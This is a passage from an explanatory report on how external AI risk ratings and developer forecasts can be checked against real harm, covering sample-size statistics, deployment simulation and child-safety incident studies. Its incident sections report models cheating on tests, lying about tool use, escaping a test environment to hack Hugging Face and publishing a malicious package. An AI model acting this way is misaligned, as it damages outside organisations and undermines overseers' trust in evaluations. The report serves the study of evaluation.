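Here p₁ and p₂ are the two chances and p̄ is their average. For chances of 10% and 30%, n is about 62. Fisher's test is more conservative than this approximation and requires about 70. The AI Safety Index covers nine companies in total.

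The formula also assumes that the chatbots fail independently. Suppose they come in groups of four that share an underlying model, with a correlation of 0.3 between incidents in the same group. The required number then grows by a factor of 1 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.9, to about 118 per tier.

Counting incidents per unit of use can make real differences between tiers much easier to detect. A yes-or-no outcome treats a chatbot with twelve incidents the same as a chatbot with one. Suppose the researcher counts every case of a more common harm, such as bad medical advice that made someone ill, and each tier handles 100 million conversations. Chatbots in the Low tier cause 20 incidents and those in the High tier cause 60, or 0.2 and 0.6 per million conversations. If the tiers were equally dangerous, each incident would be equally likely to fall in either tier, and a split this uneven would occur less than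 once in 10,000 tries. About 30 incidents in total would be enough to detect a threefold difference with 80% power. Counting adds little when a harm is so rare that hardly any chatbot causes it more than once.

This calculation assumes that the exposure figures are right, that incidents are independent and that every conversation in a tier carries the same risk. In reality, chatbots in the same tier will differ. If m chatbots have equal use and a tier expects μ incidents in total, the variance of the total is

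μ + μ²c² ÷ m

where c is the standard deviation of the chatbots' true rates divided by their average. When every chatbot in a tier has the same rate, c is 0, and the gap of 40 incidents in the example is about 4.5 standard deviations. If c is 1, it is only 2.4. Collecting ten times as many incidents raises this only to 2.8, because most of the uncertainty now comes from having just 20 chatbots per tier.

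A researcher can allow for such differences simply by shuffling the tiers among the chatbots thousands of times and counting how often the shuffled tiers produce a gap as large as the actual tiers do. If several chatbots share a model, the researcher should shuffle them as a group.

### When a correct tier is followed by no harm

A company that receives a bad tier may add safeguards, restrict who can use the model or withdraw it. If these measures work, little harm follows, and the rating looks like a false alarm even though it was correct.

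Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. Suppose a chatbot would cause 12 incidents per million conversations if nobody had warned about it. For each incident per million that an evaluator forecasts, the company adds safeguards that prevent half an incident per million. A forecast of 12 therefore lowers the rate to 6. If the evaluator then forecasts 6, the company removes some safeguards and the rate rises to 9. Repeating this with each new rate as the forecast gives 7.5, then 8.25, and the forecasts settle at 8, the only forecast that is still correct after the company acts on it. Perdomo and colleagues call such a forecast performatively stable.

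The forecasts settle only because the company's response is fairly weak. If it prevented 1.2 incidents for each one forecast, a forecast of 12 would bring the rate to zero, a forecast of zero would bring it back to 12, and the evaluator would be wrong every time. Statistical models that their developers keep retraining may partly avoid this problem. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) proves that, if the data contain a stable signal and the retraining is suitably constrained, the model converges to the direction of that signal even when its own influence is very strong. In a simple linear model, the direction is enough to rank cases correctly but not to get the rates right. This setting is very different from that of an expert panel that rates nine companies twice a year.

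Ratings can also become less accurate because they helped prevent harm. Suppose the High chatbots in the earlier example add safeguards after the ratings come out, and their chance of an incident drops from 30% to 10%. Both tiers now have the same risk and the expected Gini ratio is zero, although the ratings prevented about four chatbots from causing harm. A regulator who looked only at the Gini ratio might scrap the ratings.

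van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, describe this problem in medicine, where doctors use predictions to choose treatments. They prove that if a model is well calibrated both before doctors use it and afterwards, it has not improved their decisions. Either the treatments stayed the same, or they changed only for patients for whom the treatment made no difference. For AI tiers, this suggests that one shouldn't expect a useful warning to stay calibrated. The proof covers a simple case with two kinds of patient and a single treatment, but the reasoning seems to apply more widely.

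A prediction can also help cause the outcome it predicts. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a patient with severe lung failure and a predicted survival chance of 9%. Because this is below 10%, doctors don't put the patient on a machine that adds oxygen to the blood. The patient dies, and the death enters the data for the next version of the model as evidence that such patients rarely survive. A bad AI tier could likewise lead to bad outcomes if it drove away careful users or left the company with less money for safety, though there seems to be no evidence that this has happened.

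If a developer never releases a model, there is no outcome to compare with its rating. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. The standard example, in *The Selective Labels Problem*, is bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would have returned for trial only if the judge releases them. Limited releases cause a similar problem, because a lack of incidents while access is restricted is weak evidence of what would have happened under open access. For example, *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the US government's request, and that the government had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of their cyber capabilities.

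Suppose an evaluator puts ten models in its worst tier, developers withhold six, and one of the other four causes an incident. The incident rate among the released models is 25%. If developers had released all ten, the rate could have been anywhere from 10% (none of the six causes an incident) to 70% (all six do), and the data alone can't narrow this range.

Researchers can get a single estimate if they make two further assumptions, set out in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026): the decision to release is unrelated to the outcome once the recorded facts are taken into account, and every kind of case has some chance of release. Neither is likely to hold for AI models. Developers know things about their models that outsiders don't, and according to *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022),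 ignoring such hidden factors makes evaluations misleading. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) describes a second problem: if people always screen out the most obvious cases, those cases never appear in the data. If developers withhold every model that looks dangerous enough, reweighting the released models can't show whether they were right to do so.

### Whether companies act on what evaluators find

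How much this matters in practice depends on how often companies respond to outside findings. The best evidence comes from *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 paper from the Belfer Center, a Harvard research centre, by Casper, Singh and colleagues. They collected 1,120 findings about advanced AI models from 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026. They classed 211 as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard under developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met their criteria for significant risk.

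The researchers found no specific and proportionate public response from the company for 154 of the 179 findings, or 86%. A response counted only if the company documented a particular measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. The researchers found that governments did little more, with some uptake in policy for 40 of the 211 findings and binding action in only one case.

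These figures include only public responses. A company may fix a problem quietly, or announce a fix without crediting the evaluator, so the true share of findings that led to changes is probably higher than 14%. The study also covers individual findings rather than tiers, and a public rating of "Unacceptable" might put more pressure on a company than a technical report does.

In the power calculation, the number of chatbots the test needs depends heavily on how many the companies fix. Suppose 14% of the High chatbots get safeguards that lower their chance of an incident from 30% to 10%. The average for the tier falls to about 27%, and the test needs about 80 chatbots per tier instead of 62. If companies quietly fix half of them, the average falls to 20% and the test needs about 200. An evaluator whose High tier turns out to be harmless therefore needs evidence that the companies changed something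 before it concludes that they listened. Casper, Singh and colleagues recommend formal procedures for companies to respond to findings and for others to verify the fixes, which would also give researchers this evidence.

### Possible remedies

An experiment is the most convincing remedy. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial that gives randomly chosen carers access to a prediction model and compares their patients with those of other carers. An AI evaluator could rate 120 products, publish a random half of the tiers at once and keep the rest sealed for six months. The sealed tiers would show how well the evaluator predicts harm when nobody can react to the ratings, and comparing the two halves would show how publishing the tiers affects harm.

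Parents would go six months without a warning that the evaluator could have given them, which is hard to defend for a product the evaluator considers unacceptable. The delay is easier to defend if the evaluator can't publish all its ratings at once anyway and only has to randomise the order.

Evaluators could also give each model two tiers, one for its risk without safeguards, like OpenAI's capability levels, and one for its residual risk, which remains after safeguards are applied. Researchers would then compare only the residual-risk tier with incidents.

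The tier for risk without safeguards is difficult to check because hardly anyone uses the model in that state. Medical researchers face the same difficulty when they predict how a disease would progress without treatment. *Predicting disease progression under a “treatment-naive” counterfactual scenario* explains that such predictions should ideally be validated on untreated patients, but that doctors tend to treat patients according to their risk. Models with publicly available weights might provide some evidence, since users can often remove their safeguards, but they differ from closed models in other ways. Using two tiers therefore prevents a correct capability rating from being judged unfairly, but it doesn't provide a fair way to test that rating.

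A third remedy is to compare systems just above and below a threshold. In AILuminate, the line between Fair and Poor is at three times the reference system's score. Chatbots with ratios of 2.9 and 3.1 are nearly equally safe, but buyers and developers see different grades. Suppose systems just on the Fair side of the line later cause 6 incidents per million conversations and those just on the Poor side cause 4. The Poor grade has probably cut the rate by a third. If the whole Poor group causes 8 per million, the researcher can estimate that it would have caused 12 without the grade, assuming the grade cuts the rate by the same proportion further from the threshold.

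Errors in AILuminate's automatic marking help here, because they make it partly luck which side of the threshold a chatbot falls on. But developers can spoil the comparison by adjusting a chatbot until it just passes. The method also needs many systems close to the threshold, and there may be only a few. It doesn't work if no model above the threshold is released, or for ratings without a numerical score, such as Common Sense Media's.

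Without re-rating after each update, a tier may describe a product that no longer exists. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* argues that every medical prediction model has an expiry date, usually implicit, because patients and treatments change. AI products change faster, and Brundage and colleagues note that companies often update their systems without giving third parties the access needed to reassess them.

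If evaluators do get that access, they can record the tier, exposure and incidents of each version separately. An incident counts against the version in use when it happened. A harm that builds up over several months may involve several versions, so the plan needs a rule for dividing it among them or assigning it to one. Successive versions of a chatbot also have a lot in common, so twelve monthly updates provide less evidence than twelve separate products would.

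Evaluators should re-rate a product when it changes, whether or not anything has gone wrong. If they re-rated mainly after incidents, they would give bad tiers to products whose failures were already public, and any lawsuits and reports that followed would be counted as successful predictions. Researchers should also keep following the original cohort under its original tiers, because a parent who chose a chatbot in January for its Low rating may still be relying on that rating in June, five updates later.

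## What the tests run so far have found

Nobody appears to have checked an external risk tier against what the rated model later did. The closest attempt tested a developer's forecasts about its own models. OpenAI predicted how often GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, would misbehave in ordinary conversations, and then counted how often it did. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports the results, which are promising but weaker than the headline figures suggest.

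### Simulating a release

The method, called deployment simulation, has five steps:

1. Researchers take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. The unreleased model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. The researchers add any new kinds to their list, fix the grading instructions for each kind, and measure how often it occurs in the simulated replies. These rates are the forecasts.
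5. After the release, they apply the same grading to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Roughly 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All came from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers left out business customers, coding agents and conversations with attached files, so the rates describe only part of the models' use.

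Of the 20 categories of misbehaviour tracked, eleven concern harmful content, such as hate, unsafe help with self-harm, and encouraging emotional dependence on the chatbot. The other nine mostly concern dishonesty, such as inventing facts or falsely claiming to have finished a task.

Real conversations have an advantage over written tests, because models often notice they are being tested and may behave differently. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it classified as tests at least 98.9% of transcripts from standard tests, 5.4% of real conversations, and a similar share of simulated conversations.

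### How blind the forecasts were

Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were made without knowledge of the outcomes. For the earlier models, the researchers applied the method after the fact.

The team registered its first GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. These covered two weeks in March that had already passed, but nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until 21 April. The April forecasts are therefore frozen predictions, although they came too late to inform the decision to release the model. Outsiders have to trust that nobody looked earlier, because the data never left OpenAI.

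After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found two errors in the figures they were comparing the simulation with. One was in the estimates from a rival method, and the other was in the GPT-5.2 rate for fabricated facts, which they had recorded as 74 per 100,000 replies instead of 267.7. Correcting these errors made the simulation look worse, and they published the results from before and after the corrections. Publishing both is reassuring, but the final analysis is no longer blind.

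### Which way the rates moved

The easiest thing to forecast is whether a kind of misbehaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's existing adversarial test, a set of real prompts that had provoked bad answers. This test covers nine of the 20 categories. Across three releases, the real rates in these nine categories changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), and the adversarial test 7 (54%). Across all 20 categories, the simulation was right about the direction of 84% of changes this large.

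The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reported the 92% without mentioning that it came from only 13 cases. The two methods differed in five of them, and three of those concerned extremism. The adversarial prompts had produced no extremist answers from any of the models, so that test predicted no change, which counted as wrong. This is a real weakness, since the actual rate rose 18-fold between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. But without those three cases, the method that scored 92% would have been right in 9 out of 10 cases and the adversarial prompts in 7 out of 10. For GPT-5.4, the only model with blind forecasts, the scores were 4 out of 4 and 2 out of 4.

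The simulation is probably the better method, but these numbers are too small to show by how much. They also give some indirect evidence about AILuminate, which, like OpenAI's adversarial test, grades chatbots on prompts written to provoke bad answers. OpenAI's test often misjudged which of two successive models would misbehave more, so AILuminate's grades may not track behaviour in ordinary use.

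### How close the rates were

Across 60 pairs of category and release, the forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Much of this correlation arises because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. GPT models invent facts much more often than they praise extremists, and a forecaster who knew only that would already score well. For the 20 GPT-5.4 rates, the simulation's correlation is about 0.88, while repeating the GPT-5.2 rates gives about 0.87. The typical error is also nearly the same, a factor of about 1.75 for the simulation and 1.8 for the old rates.

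The team's main registered hypothesis was that the simulation would beat this simple baseline, and the data did not support it. The researchers scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed count. If a forecast gives a probability p of misbehaviour per reply, and K of N replies misbehave, the score is

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] ÷ N

and lower is better. On average, the simulation scored slightly worse than the old rates. The p-value was 0.66, which means that if the two methods were equally good, the simulation would do at least this well about two-thirds of the time. The forecasts registered before the release did no better, with a p-value of 0.64.

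The table shows some of the successes and failures, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
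| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools three times as often as GPT-5.2, which the old rates could not have shown. But it predicted that fabricated facts would fall by half, and they rose. These two categories almost exactly cancel out in the overall score. The simulation also missed a rise in emotional reliance, which parents who read Common Sense Media's ratings would want to know about.

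The simulation beat the old rates in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only 3 of the other 9. This makes sense, because using the old rates means forecasting no change, which is hard to beat when little changes. But nobody knows in advance which categories will change, so a forecaster can't use this finding to decide when to trust the simulation.

The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. The simulation forecast a steep fall, but the rate tripled and ended up 21 times as high as forecast. Williams and colleagues traced most of this error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one by having GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own past conversations. This keeps users' requests the same, so any remaining gap between simulated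 and real rates must come from the simulation. They estimate that with a perfectly simulated environment, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. They have since fixed what they suspect was the main cause, but only another frozen forecast can show whether the fix works.

Calculator hacking is also the best evidence that the audit in step 3 can find new problems. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the team says the audit would have caught it before that release. But that test was retrospective and involved a single, fairly common behaviour. For GPT-5.4, the audit of real conversations found nothing new. Even with 700,000 conversations, that result rules out only behaviours that occur more than about three times per 100,000 replies, and only if the audit catches every behaviour that appears at least ten times.

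OpenAI's own model, GPT-5 Thinking, graded both the simulated and the real replies. If it misses half of the unsafe answers about self-harm, it will probably miss half both before and after release. The forecast would then look accurate even though both rates were half the true ones. OpenAI had validated the graders in earlier work, but outsiders can't check them on these conversations, which are private.

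### Whether outsiders could do the same

An external evaluator has no access to ChatGPT's recent conversations, but could start from public ones. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested this with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users had agreed to share their chats in exchange for free access to older OpenAI models. Sheahan and Carroll, who also worked on the main study, took about 100,000 of these conversations and had five recent OpenAI models each write a new final reply. They compared the rates of misbehaviour in these replies, across 19 categories, with OpenAI's figures for real use.

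In the categories that concern the model's honesty and conduct, the forecasts were wrong by an average factor of 3.6 when the grader could read the model's private reasoning and 4.0 when it could not, which is the usual situation for an outsider. Williams and colleagues give somewhat lower figures because they included fewer models. Some forecasts were much further off, and covering 95% of cases requires allowing for an error of a factor of about 11 in either direction. A forecast of 10 per 100,000 would therefore be compatible with an actual rate from 1 to 110 per 100,000.

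Errors of this size might not matter for a rating if they affected every model equally, because the models would still be in the right order. Sheahan and Carroll checked this by ranking the models within each category, once by WildChat rates and once by real rates. The average rank correlation was 0.57, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. With five models, swapping only the best and third-best gives a correlation of 0.6. Williams and colleagues report a similar test on three of the models, in which using WildChat to pick the better of two models was right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

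This is useful to an outsider who has nothing better, but it would not support a five-tier scale. The tested models were also successive products of one company, and WildChat consists of conversations with that company's earlier models, so the method may work less well for other developers. However, its ranking of models from several developers largely agrees with that of Petri, an auditing tool from Anthropic.

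WildChat works worst for behaviour connected with agents, which are models that use tools and carry out long tasks. Sheahan and Carroll put six categories in this group, including lying about tools and misrepresenting finished work, and found errors about 37 times as large as in the other categories. It is unclear how this fits with the average error of 3.6, which covers many of the same categories, but they probably calculated the two figures differently. A plausible reason for the larger errors is that WildChat contains little agent-like use. Two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two messages from the user, and people in 2023 seldom asked a chatbot to work alone for an hour.

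OpenAI has made some progress on simulating agents from its own data. Williams and colleagues took about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees and had a second language model imitate the tools, with access to the original session, the code and past tool responses. When a model had to pick the real session from a pair, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, so it did little better than guessing. This shows that the simulation is realistic, but it doesn't yet show that forecasts based on it are accurate.

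### From misbehaviour to injury

Both studies predict how often a model gives a bad reply. To connect these predictions with external risk tiers, researchers would have to show that products in worse tiers give more bad replies, and that bad replies lead to harm.

The first of these is feasible. A researcher could run chatbots with different AILuminate grades on WildChat conversations and see whether those graded Poor misbehave more often than those graded Good. This would not require incident reports or help from the developers, although errors in WildChat would affect the results.

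The second is much harder. GPT-5.4 gave unsafe help with self-harm in 3.7 of every 100,000 replies. At that rate, a billion replies would include 37,000 unsafe ones. If one in 1,000 of those contributed to an injury, 37 people would be hurt, but if only one in 100,000 did, there would probably be no injuries. Neither study measures the share of unsafe replies that contribute to an injury, and it surely varies between users. A single teenager in crisis might receive dozens of the unsafe replies, while most of the others might go to novelists and students.

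Yu and colleagues, whose review of 210 safety benchmarks supplied the earlier correction for how common each kind of request is, also try to estimate the later steps. For copyright, they multiply the share of adversarial requests that GPT-4 Turbo failed to refuse (0.6%), the share of queries that are of this kind (about 1%), the share of infringements that lead to legal action (about 0.2%), a medium-sized platform's queries per year (3.6 million) and the average damages ($31,591). This gives a liability of roughly $10,000 a year. They call this an illustration, and each number could easily be far off, but it covers every step from a test score to a loss. A similar estimate for self-harm would need the share of unsafe replies that lead to injury, which court statistics don't provide.

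Their second example concerns American teenagers who ask chatbots about mental health. Yu and colleagues combine the quality of each model's answers with estimates of how many teenagers use the model and how severe their problems are. For conversations about suicide attempts, the estimated burden of potential harm is about 14 times as high for GPT-5.6 Sol as for Claude Sonnet 5, even though both models gave inadequate answers 12.5% of the time. The burdens differ because Yu and colleagues assume that ChatGPT has 59% of this use and Claude 3%. The burden per conversation is about a third lower for GPT-5.6 Sol. A health agency deciding where to intervene needs the total, while a parent choosing a chatbot needs the figure per conversation. A risk tier that doesn't specify which figure it uses could mislead either of them. Both figures are estimates of poor answers, weighted by severity, and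 Yu and colleagues did not observe any injuries.

The review also suggests why tests may miss harm altogether, even when a model scores well. Of the 210 benchmarks, 81% test only for risks that their designers had defined in advance, and would not have found something like calculator hacking. In addition, 68% test only single exchanges, whereas emotional dependence may build up over months without any one reply looking dangerous.

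### What went wrong in 1,331 incidents involving children

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) works backwards from 1,331 publicly reported incidents in which AI harmed a child or plausibly could have. About 86% came from the OECD's incident monitor. For each incident, the researchers chose the one failure most directly involved.

| Main failure | Incidents | Share |
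| --- | --- | --- |
| How an organisation designed, deployed or governed the product | 779 | 59% |
| Misuse | 297 | 22% |
| The model's behaviour | 196 | 15% |
| Privacy and data handling | 59 | 4% |

In one case, a weapons detector at a school near Baltimore flagged a bag of crisps as a gun, and armed police handcuffed a student. Jiao and colleagues attribute the incident to the model, but point out that the harm was serious because no person checked the alarm before the police acted. In another case, pupils at a Spanish school used an app to make fake nude pictures of female classmates. The girls had never used the app, so any measure of exposure that counts users would leave them out.

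Jiao and colleagues conclude that tests of models alone cannot predict the most often documented kinds of harm to children. Despite the paper's title, they did not check the benchmark scores of the models in the documented incidents, so they based the conclusion on the type of failure.

The boundaries between the types therefore matter, and some are debatable. The largest group, with 398 of the 779 incidents, is "violation of contextual norms". In one of these, Snap's chatbot My AI discussed age-inappropriate topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. A tester posing as a 13-year-old, as Common Sense Media's testers do, could have found this. Another 146 incidents involve products that encouraged too much trust or attachment, which a tester might also notice. Counting both groups as behaviour that tests could detect would raise the model's share from 15% to 56%. The researchers treat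 their findings on failure types as provisional because agreement between the two people who classified the incidents was only moderate.

The study therefore gives some support to rating whole products rather than models alone, as Common Sense Media does. It can't show which products are more dangerous, because it counts reports and has no data on how much each product is used.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) use the term "evaluation gap" in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* for the weak link between test results and real-world behaviour. They add that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, and that there is no established way to validate developers' decisions about which risks are acceptable. Their evidence ends in December 2025, before the forecasts for GPT-5.4. Deployment simulation narrows the gap somewhat for everyday misbehaviour, but much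 less for agents.

### What evaluators had published before three incidents

In the summer of 2026, several developers disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations' computer systems during security tests. Readers can check what external evaluators had already published about these models or their developers. The cases below illustrate this, but they were chosen because something went wrong, so they leave out warnings that no incident followed and can't validate anyone's ratings.

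On 26 June, METR (2026) published a summary of its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's new flagship model. METR tries to measure how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete half the time. For Sol, the estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR treated the model's cheating, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. The model had exploited bugs in the test environment and extracted hidden solutions. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* quotes METR as finding more of this behavior than in "any public model we have evaluated".

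Less than four weeks later, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a secure test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reported that they did it to cheat on an evaluation.

METR had identified the right kind of problem, but it had not forecast that a model would attack another company or estimated how likely this was. Its finding also concerned Sol, and a strict test would count it only for incidents involving the same version. The published summary may leave out some of what METR knew, because METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text. OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

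OpenAI had rated Sol's cybersecurity capability High, one level below the top. The break-in is consistent with this rating, but a summer without incidents would have been equally consistent with it.

In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage its users or developer. METR mainly disagreed with Anthropic about how well the tests could detect misalignment (a tendency to act against the developer's intentions). It thought the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results.

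When METR raised its doubts, neither it nor Anthropic knew that an early version of the model had broken into outside systems in January. Anthropic discovered this only in August. The incident therefore can't have influenced METR's doubts, even though they came after it, so this is a fairer check than most ratings issued after a scandal allow. The doubts look well founded, but they concerned the quality of the tests, and METR could have been right about that even if the model had never done anything wrong.

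After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched the records of its own security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in six of 141,006 test runs, involving Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model. An outside partner had built the tests, and a misconfiguration gave the models internet access although they had been told they had none. In the most worrying case, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed.

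The closest thing to an earlier external assessment is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It covered the four weeks to 16 March, and the earliest of these three incidents dates from April. It was also about agents the companies use internally, so an accident in a partner's security test barely falls within its scope, if at all.

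Evaluators who rate only released products would have had little chance of forecasting any of Anthropic's incidents. The incidents happened in the kind of tests Anthropic runs before a release, and the internal model was never meant for general release. This supports the view in METR's June progress report (METR, 2026) that assessing a company periodically is more promising than assessing a single model when it comes out.

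Six runs out of 141,006 is about 4 per 100,000, and developers rarely publish both numbers. But the rate is uncertain because the first search missed a set of records that contained the Opus 4.6 incident. Anthropic later searched about 481 million records and found no further cases of similar severity. It doesn't say how many of the 141,006 runs involved each model, so readers can't compare the models' rates.

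Anthropic also changed its view of the incidents. In July it considered them closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because the models had been told that everything was simulated. In a longer assessment in September, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence with bias, and that its own audits before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". A researcher counting only model failures would have recorded no incidents in July and three in September. Anthropic has engaged METR to investigate the incidents independently.

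The models in Anthropic's tests ran without the safeguards that protect its released products. The incidents are therefore weak evidence about residual risk, but they do bear on ratings of what a model could do without safeguards, which are otherwise hard to check. The same is true of an incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported in August. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's testing, after the institute had deliberately given it access.

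These incidents are weak evidence against the AI Safety Index, whose July edition placed Anthropic first and OpenAI close behind. Counting them would penalise Anthropic for searching its own records, since two of the affected organisations had not noticed anything. Most of the incidents also happened before the index came out, although the public learned of them later.

Anthropic has since built a simulation of the situation Mythos 5 was in. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. Anthropic designed this test with the incident in mind, so Mythos 5's poor result doesn't show that the test could have predicted the incident. The lower figure for the newer models could serve as a forecast if someone recorded it now and later compared the models' incidents per test run.

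To find out how often external evaluators' warnings come true, a researcher would have to start from the warnings. The 179 significant findings that Casper, Singh and colleagues collected would make a suitable cohort. For each finding, reviewers could check whether the model later caused the kind of incident described. They could then compare how often this happened with how often similar models caused such incidents when evaluators had reported no such problem.

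## What can be learned when the harm is rare or has never happened

The harms that worry governments most, such as an AI-assisted attack that kills thousands of people, appear never to have happened, so researchers have no incidents to compare with the warnings. An evaluator can still calculate how high the risk could be. It can also test its risk tiers on milder or more common failures, but then it needs a reason to think the results apply to severe ones.

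### The rule of three

If each of n independent trials has a chance p of ending in harm, the chance that none of them does is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance has dropped to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When p is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is almost exactly −p. Taking logarithms of both sides then gives np ≈ −ln 0.05 = 2.996, or

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

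This is the rule of three, which *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) credits to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

Suppose a tester reads 100,000 conversations with a chatbot and finds none in which it encourages suicide. If the true rate were above 3 per 100,000, the tester would have found at least one case more than 95% of the time. That result is useful for a small service, but a chatbot with a billion conversations a month could still encourage suicide 30,000 times a month without contradicting the test. To rule out a rate of one in 10 million with the same confidence, the tester would need to read 30 million conversations and find no cases.

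A chatbot that could never encourage suicide would get the same bound, so the bound does not estimate the rate. It also assumes that the grader notices every case. If the grader misses half of them, the bound doubles to 6 per 100,000.

### How little a clean test shows about rare harm

Kaur asks how far a clean result should change someone's mind. Take two hypotheses about a model, that it gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000 or to one in 2,000. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. The likelihood ratio compares how probable a clean result is under each hypothesis:

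[(1 − 0.001) ÷ (1 − 0.0005)]⁵²⁰ ≈ 0.77

A ratio of 1 would mean the test provided no evidence either way. With a ratio of 0.77, someone who considered the two hypotheses equally likely should now give the worse one a probability of 43.5% instead of 50%. A single harmful answer among the 520 would have been stronger evidence, with a ratio of 1.54 in favor of the worse hypothesis.

The test looks weaker than it is because the two hypotheses are close together. But even if the alternative is a model that never gives a harmful answer, the ratio is only 0.59, because a model that fails once in 1,000 prompts has a 59% chance of passing.

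The same 520 prompts are much more informative about common harm. If the hypotheses are one harmful answer in 100 and one in 200, a clean result cuts the odds of the worse one about fourteenfold. Kaur therefore rejects the view that safety benchmarks are close to worthless, and instead calculates the harm rate below which they stop being informative:

p_min ≈ −ln τ ÷ [N(1 − r)]

N is the largest number of prompts a tester can run, r is the acceptable harm rate divided by the worrying one, and τ is the likelihood ratio the test has to reach. If N is 100,000 and r and τ are both one half, the boundary is a worrying rate of about 1.4 in 100,000. If the worrying rate is lower than that, a test that finds no harm cuts the odds that the model has the worrying rate, rather than the acceptable one, by less than half.

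This boundary depends on the choice of r and τ. Setting r to 0 and τ to 0.05 turns the formula into the rule of three, with a boundary of 3 in 100,000. Kaur suggests deriving τ from how bad each kind of error would be. A regulator who starts from even odds and thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one needs a τ of 0.01. For a harm rate of one in 10,000, that requires about 92,000 clean prompts. Ten times as many prompts lower the boundary only by a factor of ten.

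All these figures assume that the trials are approximately independent. Test designers often write many variations on one template, and a model that refuses the first will probably refuse the rest. If prompts come in families of 25 with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, the correction used earlier for chatbots that share a model divides the sample size by 3.4. AdvBench would then be equivalent to about 153 independent prompts, and the likelihood ratio of 0.77 would weaken to roughly 0.93.

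It can also be unclear what counts as a trial. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on Claude 2, an older model that gave a response worse than a fixed refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. The model answered each prompt five times, but Anthropic did not report how many of the 1,640 answers were bad. A reader can therefore put bounds on the share of prompts that lead to bad answers, but not on how often users would receive one.

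Even a perfect count sets no upper limit on the harm rate in ordinary use without an assumption about how the test prompts relate to real ones. The same is true of AILuminate's scores.

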